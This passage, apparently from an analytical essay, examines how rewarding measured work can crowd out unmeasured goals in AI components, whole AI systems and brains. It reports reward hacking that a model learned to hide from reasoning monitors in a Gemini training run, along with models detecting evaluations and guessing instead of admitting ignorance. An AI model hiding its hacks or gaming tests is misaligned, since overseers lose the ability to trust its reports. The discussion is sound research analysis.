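The best reply is that selection can produce neglect even if no component wants a reward. Suppose a search begins with equal numbers of balanced components, which divide one unit of effort equally between two goals, and narrow components, which put all of it into the first. Effort e on either goal produces √e. In each round, the search copies every component in proportion to its score.

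If the score counts only the first goal, a narrow component scores 1 and a balanced one 0.71. Balanced components make up a third of the population after two rounds and 3% after ten. By then the population neglects the second goal almost completely, although no component has changed its behaviour or tried to score well. Adding rounds has much the same effect as strengthening the incentive, so stopping the search early weakens the incentive.

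Selection on the whole's success has the opposite effect. If copying depends on the total output from both goals, a balanced component scores 1.41 and a narrow one 1, so the narrow components fall to 3% after ten rounds. This happens even if nobody measures the second goal separately or knows that it matters. A firm that ruins its reputation can go bankrupt even though its accounts never included a figure for reputation. This is an important advantage over a bonus, which can depend only on what somebody has measured.

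Selection on the whole's success can prevent neglect only if the search includes some components that do the unmeasured work, neglecting that work harms the whole before the search ends, and each component makes enough difference to the result. Suppose a whole has 100 equally important components, and that a whole with one narrow component is only 0.3% less successful than one whose components are all balanced. If wholes are copied in proportion to their success, those with a narrow component take about 1,200 rounds to fall from half the population to 3%, even if luck plays no part. When components were selected on their own scores, narrow ones rose from half to 97% in ten rounds. So if an agent often picks its components by their scores, and is only occasionally tested on its own success, narrow components will tend to replace balanced ones.

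Success also shows only what worked under past conditions. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that the dirt it collects is destroyed, so it keeps the room clean and does well in any test of cleaning. If it learned that the dirt still exists, it would lose its reason to clean. Demski and Garrabrant give evolution as a real example. Natural selection acts on how well whole organisms reproduce, yet it has produced organisms that want many other things.

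Selection may even produce components that pursue a high score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses AI systems that seek reward and related systems that pursue other things that would lead training to favour them. Some of these systems pursue the return on a single action rather than on a whole episode, but both kinds behave alike in typical situations, so a search that looks only at behaviour in those situations can't distinguish them. A component that pursues its score would respond to a change in the reward as an employee does, so the argument from incentives would apply to it after all.

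### Tasks that help each other and plentiful resources

Even a component that acts only to raise its score may do unmeasured work if this makes the measured work easier. For instance, a component that learns to recognize faces may then recognize expressions more easily, because both tasks use much of the same processing. A whole that rewarded only face recognition would then get some expression recognition as well.

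With no risk premium to pay, the denominator of the 1991 formula is 1, which leaves:

α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

This assumes that the component takes into account the cost of its resources to the whole. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, in which a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 and C₁₂ is k.

| How the tasks interact | Best α | Unmeasured effort without a reward | Unmeasured effort at the best α |
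|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (k = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Independent (k = 0) | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Complements (k = −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Weak incentives are right only in the first row. In the second row, the whole should reward measured work at its full value. Holmström and Milgrom used independent tasks as a benchmark. If the errors in the measures are also independent, the principal can set each reward without considering the others. In the third row, as with complements in a firm, the whole should reward measured work at more than its value.

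Complements also remove what seemed a serious obstacle for components, their lack of unpaid effort. If we drop the last term of the cost function, the component does nothing without a reward. But with k = −0.5 and α = 1.5, it puts 2 units of effort into the measured task and 1 into the unmeasured one. It does the unmeasured task only because this makes the measured one easier, but the whole still benefits.

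Tasks may also be independent because resources are plentiful. If a component can always get more computing power at a constant price, work on one goal doesn't have to take resources from another. This is less common for people, whose working hours are limited.

The best reply is that plentiful resources may become scarce. If the component in the example with complements and unpaid effort has only 4 units of effort in total, it divides them equally without a reward, which is the best possible division. With a reward of 1.5, it puts 2.5 units into the measured task and 1.5 into the other. The same reward raised unmeasured effort from 2 to 3 when effort was plentiful, but now lowers it from 2 to 1.5. The best α is therefore zero, because the limit on total effort outweighs the help the tasks still give each other.

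The way a component is scored partly determines whether it reaches such a limit. If the score stops rising once the work is good enough, the component has no reason to use all the resources available. But a capable component may keep working until none are left if more effort always raises the score a little. If it can draw on resources that other components need, it may not neglect its own goals at all, and the neglect will appear elsewhere in the agent.

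### The facts that divide the two views

Both views are compatible with the 1991 model, and they differ mainly over four facts about a component. Someone who could experiment on an agent could investigate each of them:

- Whether goals compete for resources. An experimenter could strengthen the reward for measured work and see whether unmeasured work falls, and then repeat the test with more computing power. If the fall disappears, scarcity was probably the cause.
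- What the component does without a reward. Switching off its score, without retraining it, would show whether it already does some unmeasured work. If it does none, a reward can't reduce that work, but somebody still has to find another way to get it done.
- What shapes the component. If its behaviour changes as soon as it learns of a new reward, it is responding to incentives. If its behaviour changes only after further training, selection or reinforcement is the better explanation. A component that someone designed and fixed in place would not change in either case.
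- Whether the whole's success ever reaches the component. The experimenter could look for cases in which a component scored well but harmed the whole, and find out whether the agent later changed or replaced it.

A component that has scarce resources, makes no effort without reward and is scored narrowly will neglect unmeasured goals unless something corrects it. Failures of the whole can correct it only if they lead to changes in the component responsible, so whether they do matters most under these conditions.

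## What trained AI systems and brains show

Unlike employers, AI researchers can copy an agent, reward the copy for one task, and compare it with the original on everything else. Most of these comparisons test a whole system trained as one piece, so they provide only indirect evidence about components. But they show whether rewarding a checkable task reduces other work when fatigue and hopes of promotion are not factors.

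### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Developers now commonly train language models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied how this training affects something it doesn't reward, a model's willingness to say that a question can't be answered.

Researchers trained four fairly small models on about 40,000 problems from maths competitions. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, such as a word problem missing a necessary number.

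Refusals fell in all four models and on all three sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Two of the other models ended up refusing 1% or less of the questions in every set.

The reward made this likely because every training problem had an answer, so "I don't know" always earned nothing. A wrong guess also earned nothing, so a guess with probability p of being right earned p on average, which was better than "I don't know" however small p was. With a penalty of c for wrong answers, guessing would have increased the expected reward only when p was above c/(1 + c), which is 20% for c = 0.25 and 50% for c = 1.

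Refusing and guessing are perfect substitutes because a model can give only one reply to each question. They don't compete for time the way drill and discussion do in Holmström and Milgrom's example, and refusing is probably less work than guessing.

The reward also never applied to an unanswerable question. The models learned not to refuse problems that had answers, and then behaved the same way with problems that didn't. This looks more like Turner's account of reinforcement, in which training strengthens habits, than like an employee pursuing a bonus. The gradual learning also fits his account. When Shi and colleagues later rewarded refusals, the models took 50 to 150 training steps to learn to refuse, although they had been told from the start to admit ignorance.

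### Rewarding refusals as well

As a remedy, the researchers improved the measure by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Test | Standard training | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses unanswerable word problems | 8% | 85% |
| Refuses unanswerable competition problems | 2% | 90% |
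| Refuses unanswerable factual questions | 9% | 99% |
| Solves grade-school problems | 90% | 85% |
| Solves harder problems (MATH-500) | 72% | 72% |
| Solves 2023 competition problems | 57% | 50% |

The last row is based on only 40 problems, so the difference amounts to about three of them.

The rewards give us reason to think the models could tell the two kinds of problem apart, even though a model that refused everything would also score 100% on the first three rows. If a model solved half of the answerable problems but couldn't distinguish them from the unanswerable ones, it would earn an average of 0.45 per problem by answering everything and 0.1 by refusing everything, so it would learn never to refuse. Three of the four models nevertheless came to refuse at least 70% of the unanswerable questions in every set, so they must have recognized many of the unanswerable maths problems.

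The result for factual questions is less convincing, because it doesn't establish Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. All five of their tests with answerable questions were in maths, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything outside maths would have produced the same 99%.

The new measure was imperfect. Another AI model had written the unanswerable problems, and two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 and judged about one in eight to be faulty. Training on the full set still restored refusals, much as an inaccurate audit can improve a contract.

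The researchers also varied the share of unanswerable problems in the training data from zero to 50%. Qwen2.5-7B refused less than 20% of unanswerable questions at shares of 0% and 1%, about 80% at a share of 10%, and 95% at 30% and 50%. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% over the whole range. The smallest model hardly changed until the share reached 30%, when its refusal rate jumped to about 90%. The unanswerable problems replaced answerable ones, so a model trained on more of them also had less practice at maths. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of less practice from a trade-off between the two tasks.

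Similarly, *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning worsens hallucinations in models that generate visual content, partly because the feedback concentrates on local details. A modified training method, which changes how the model learns from its reward, reduced the more serious hallucinations by 38% and small visual flaws by 49%. The researchers think further progress also requires better reward models.

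### How much there is to lose

Whether such neglect makes a system worse overall depends on where the system started. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two valuable features, x and y. Total value is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require that:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

A process that maximizes x alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Total value falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the process starts with 3 of each, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if it starts with 2 of each.

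Neth uses this example against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose second theorem shows that optimizing an incomplete objective does great harm if some feature the objective omits can fall far enough. Often it can't fall that far. A model can't refuse less than 0% of the time, and the four models refused at most about 20% of unanswerable questions on average before training. Training could therefore reduce this unrewarded work only slightly, as with the Indian teachers who did little teaching without a bonus. The standard training may well have improved the models for someone who asks mostly answerable questions, but it would make them worse for someone who relies on the model to notice when a patient's file lacks a test result.

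### A model that learned to keep quiet

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a training run that put pressure directly on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's main figures, which concern *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

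The run was small and wasn't part of any released model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Use of the related terms fell much more, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned.

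In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused mentions to fall. It is weaker evidence that the pressure affected how much the model hacked, because models may get better at finding shortcuts as training goes on, with or without such pressure.

In the audit example, the agent had to spend effort to hide manipulation, so the audit remained useful. But a model can leave a sentence out of its written reasoning with almost no effort, and an agent that can hide everything without effort has no reason to manipulate less. Cheng adds that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which would make hiding even easier.

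At the start of the run, the model's reasoning revealed nearly nine in ten hacks, but it became less informative as the pressure continued. That is a reason for developers not to reward or penalize what a model writes while reasoning. Hong and colleagues similarly suggested that factory managers observe unrewarded work without basing pay on it.

Training put pressure on one part of the model's output but changed the model as a whole. So this run, like the studies of refusal, can't show what a separately rewarded component would do.

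### AI systems built from parts

Evidence on components has to come from systems whose parts have their own rewards. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton described an early design, a hierarchy of managers that each set tasks for the sub-managers below them. Under a rule called *reward hiding*, a sub-manager earns its reward by carrying out its manager's command, whether or not this helps with the manager's own task. A sub-manager that disobeys earns nothing, even if its manager succeeds.

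The rule lets the lower levels learn before the upper levels have learned which tasks to set. In a maze, a sub-manager can become good at crossing its own small area even while its manager still sends it the wrong way. Dayan and Hinton found that their system explored a maze more efficiently than an ordinary learner without a hierarchy.

Reward hiding deliberately gives each component a narrow goal. In Baker's terms, it trades more distortion for less noise, because a sub-manager's reward no longer depends on its superiors' mistakes. The maze was a poor test of the harm this distortion can do, because the only task was to find the way to a goal, and a sub-manager had no other kind of work to neglect.

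Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, do the opposite and fit each component's reward to the success of the whole. They study *compound AI systems*, in which several components, such as language models and search tools, pass their results to one another. Each component k has a local reward function rₖ, which scores its output y for a given input x. They want the function to satisfy this condition for any two outputs y⁺ and y⁻:

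if rₖ(x, y⁺) ≥ rₖ(x, y⁻), then E[R | y⁺] ≥ E[R | y⁻]

Here R is the score of the final result, and E[R | y] is its average when the component produces y and the later components work as usual. A component then can't raise its own reward by choosing an output that makes the final result worse on average. Earlier research on collectives called nearly the same condition "factored".

To fit the reward function for one component, Wu and colleagues follow these steps:

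1. Run the system as far as that component and have it produce two different outputs.
2. Run the later components with each output and average the final scores.
3. Label the output with the higher average as the better one.
4. Train the reward function to score the better output higher, and repeat with other inputs.

The labels are noisy because the later components don't always do the same thing. Suppose one output leads to a correct final answer 60% of the time and the other 40% of the time. With ten runs for each, the worse output will come out ahead about one time in eight. With 40 runs each, this falls to about 3%, but the researchers have to run part of the system four times as often. Once they have fitted a local reward, they can try many versions of a component without running everything else.

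A local reward can also go out of date. If the component that writes the final answer improves, it may need the search component to find different documents, and the old reward for searching will favour the wrong ones. Wu and colleagues therefore refit the rewards with a small amount of new data whenever a component changes. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proposal to keep revising a robot's objective, and it shows the proposal can be practical when someone can score the final result.

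Across five systems, including a product recommender and one for medical analysis, the method beat strong alternatives by an average of 11.92%. That is a relative improvement, so a 50% success rate would rise to about 56%. It was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy, an alternative that tunes the instructions given to language models, improved a question-answering system but could make the product recommender worse.

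Optimas differs from the alternatives in several ways, including which settings it can adjust, so the comparison doesn't quite show that poorly fitted component rewards harm the whole system or that fitting them fixes this. Optimas also accepts a change to a component only if it improves the whole system's final result on a set of test cases. This check would reject many harmful changes even if the local rewards were badly distorted.

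The theory behind the method is also limited. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, their procedure reaches a point where changing any single component would not improve the whole, but changing two at once still might. Suppose stairs and a landing can each be narrow or wide, and a house is worth 1 if both are narrow, 2 if both are wide, and 0 if they don't match. A process that starts with both narrow and changes one at a time will never widen either, because widening only one would reduce the house's value to 0.

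The local rewards also leave out anything missing from R. If the final score for a medical system covers only whether its answer is correct, local rewards fitted to that score give no component an incentive to explain its answer clearly. Optimas is therefore good evidence that a system can pass a measured goal on to its components, but it provides little evidence about unmeasured goals.

Tests of Holmström and Milgrom's rule of separating tasks by how easy they are to measure are harder to find. The closest is an experiment in which Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan tried their reference-list example on copies of OpenAI's language models, including GPT-5.4. Combining the lists produced balances of topics that a single copy would not. But the researchers divided the work by topic, and no topic was harder to measure than another.

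Their theory also bears on the strength of incentives. In their model, giving a copy more computing power increases its output without changing the set of mixtures the designer can get from it, much as a higher α does in Baker's model.

### Dopamine as a proxy

Brains also consist of parts that learn from a signal. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a single mechanism, *proxy failure*, occurs in brains, economies and ecosystems. They think that whenever a system rewards or selects using an imperfect proxy, pressure tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. Their neuroscience example is dopamine.

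Short bursts of activity in the brain's dopamine neurons seem to signal a *prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. The animal can use this error to correct its expectations. Let V be the value it expects from an option and r the reward it receives. After each try, V moves some way in the direction of the error:

error = r − V

If food is worth 10 to the animal, V rises until it reaches 10. The error is then zero and learning stops.

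Suppose that a drug is worth only 2 to the animal but acts directly on the dopamine neurons, adding 12 to the signal. The error is then 2 + 12 − V, so V rises to 14. The animal will choose the drug over the food, although the food is worth five times as much. This greatly simplifies addiction, but it shows how an otherwise accurate signal can fail when something changes the signal without changing the value it represents.

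Neth distinguishes proxies that omit part of a goal from proxies that people use because they correlate with the goal. In this example, dopamine is the second kind. The drug works like manipulation in Baker's model because it raises the measure without raising value. It also leads to neglect, because an animal that spends its day seeking the drug has less time to look for food.

In one of about twenty commentaries published with the article, Ainslie (2024) raises a serious difficulty for its argument. He points out that natural selection is too slow to guide everyday behaviour, so an animal's goals have to come from patterns of reward. Addictions are rewarded in the same way as useful choices, and in his view differ from them only in timing. If he is right, the brain contains no separate record of what the drug is "really" worth, and the figure of 2 in the example is an outsider's judgement.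 An addict who wants to quit would then face a conflict between quick and slow rewards, rather than between a proxy and a true goal.

I think the idea of proxy failure still applies despite this objection if the goal is survival and reproduction, because a drug can harm both regardless of what the brain records.

Natural selection does correct brains that pursue the wrong things, but this takes many generations. A new drug can spread in a few years, so the correction comes far too late.

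Another commentator objected that words like "goal" and "agent" mislead when they cover everything from physiology to economics. A third compared proxies with the rules of thumb people use to make decisions, which also rely on proxies but don't fail in this way, perhaps because nothing involved gains from exploiting them. That is the case where the agent and the principal want the same thing, and a fixed wage achieves the first best.

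In addiction, the party that exploits the dopamine signal is often outside the brain, such as a company that sells an addictive product, so addiction doesn't require a brain circuit that competes for dopamine at the expense of others. Studies of rats and humans also suggest that dopamine helps animals learn about features of a reward that don't affect its value, so it may not be a single score. John and colleagues base their argument on existing findings, not a new experiment. The argument makes neglect inside a brain plausible, but they did not measure it.

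### Varying the strength of a reward

The multitask model's most distinctive prediction is that as the reward for measured work rises, unmeasured work should fall, and the principal should often do best with a reward of intermediate strength. Neth mentions an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues (2023) that comes close to testing this in whole AI systems. They trained language models against an imperfect reward model and used a second, larger reward model to stand in for the true goal. As training continued, the score from the imperfect reward model kept rising, while the score from the larger one rose at first and then fell.

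The amount of training corresponds to α here, and the best amount is between zero and the maximum. But Gao and colleagues measured only overall value, so their result doesn't show which kinds of work the models did less of. Overall value could fall because the models neglected useful qualities, as in Holmström and Milgrom's model, or because they did useless work that only the imperfect reward model rewarded, as in Baker's.

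Shi and colleagues measured one unrewarded quality, and it fell as Wang and Huang's model predicts. But they varied the share of training problems that rewarded refusal, and they did so in whole models rather than separate components. Optimas has components with separate rewards, but Wu and colleagues judged it by the final result. None of these studies varied the strength of a component's reward and then measured that component's unrewarded work.

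The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one about components. Strong training on a measured task can reduce an unmeasured quality of a whole system, at least when the task and the quality directly exclude each other. Rewarding that quality too can restore it with a modest loss elsewhere. Components can serve the whole well when somebody can score the final result. The evidence from brains gives another reason to expect trouble when something can act on the reward signal itself.

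The missing experiment looks feasible. A researcher could take a compound system, change how strongly one component learns from its local reward, and record some quality that neither the local reward nor the final score covers, such as whether a search component checks the dates of its sources. She would also have to keep the component from adjusting its behaviour to the test. Hong and colleagues did this in the Chinese factories by hiding their inspectors, but it may be harder with language models, which sometimes detect that they are being tested. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a post about how training shapes Google's models, includes a measure of how often a model seems to detect an evaluation, and an experiment on components would probably need one too.
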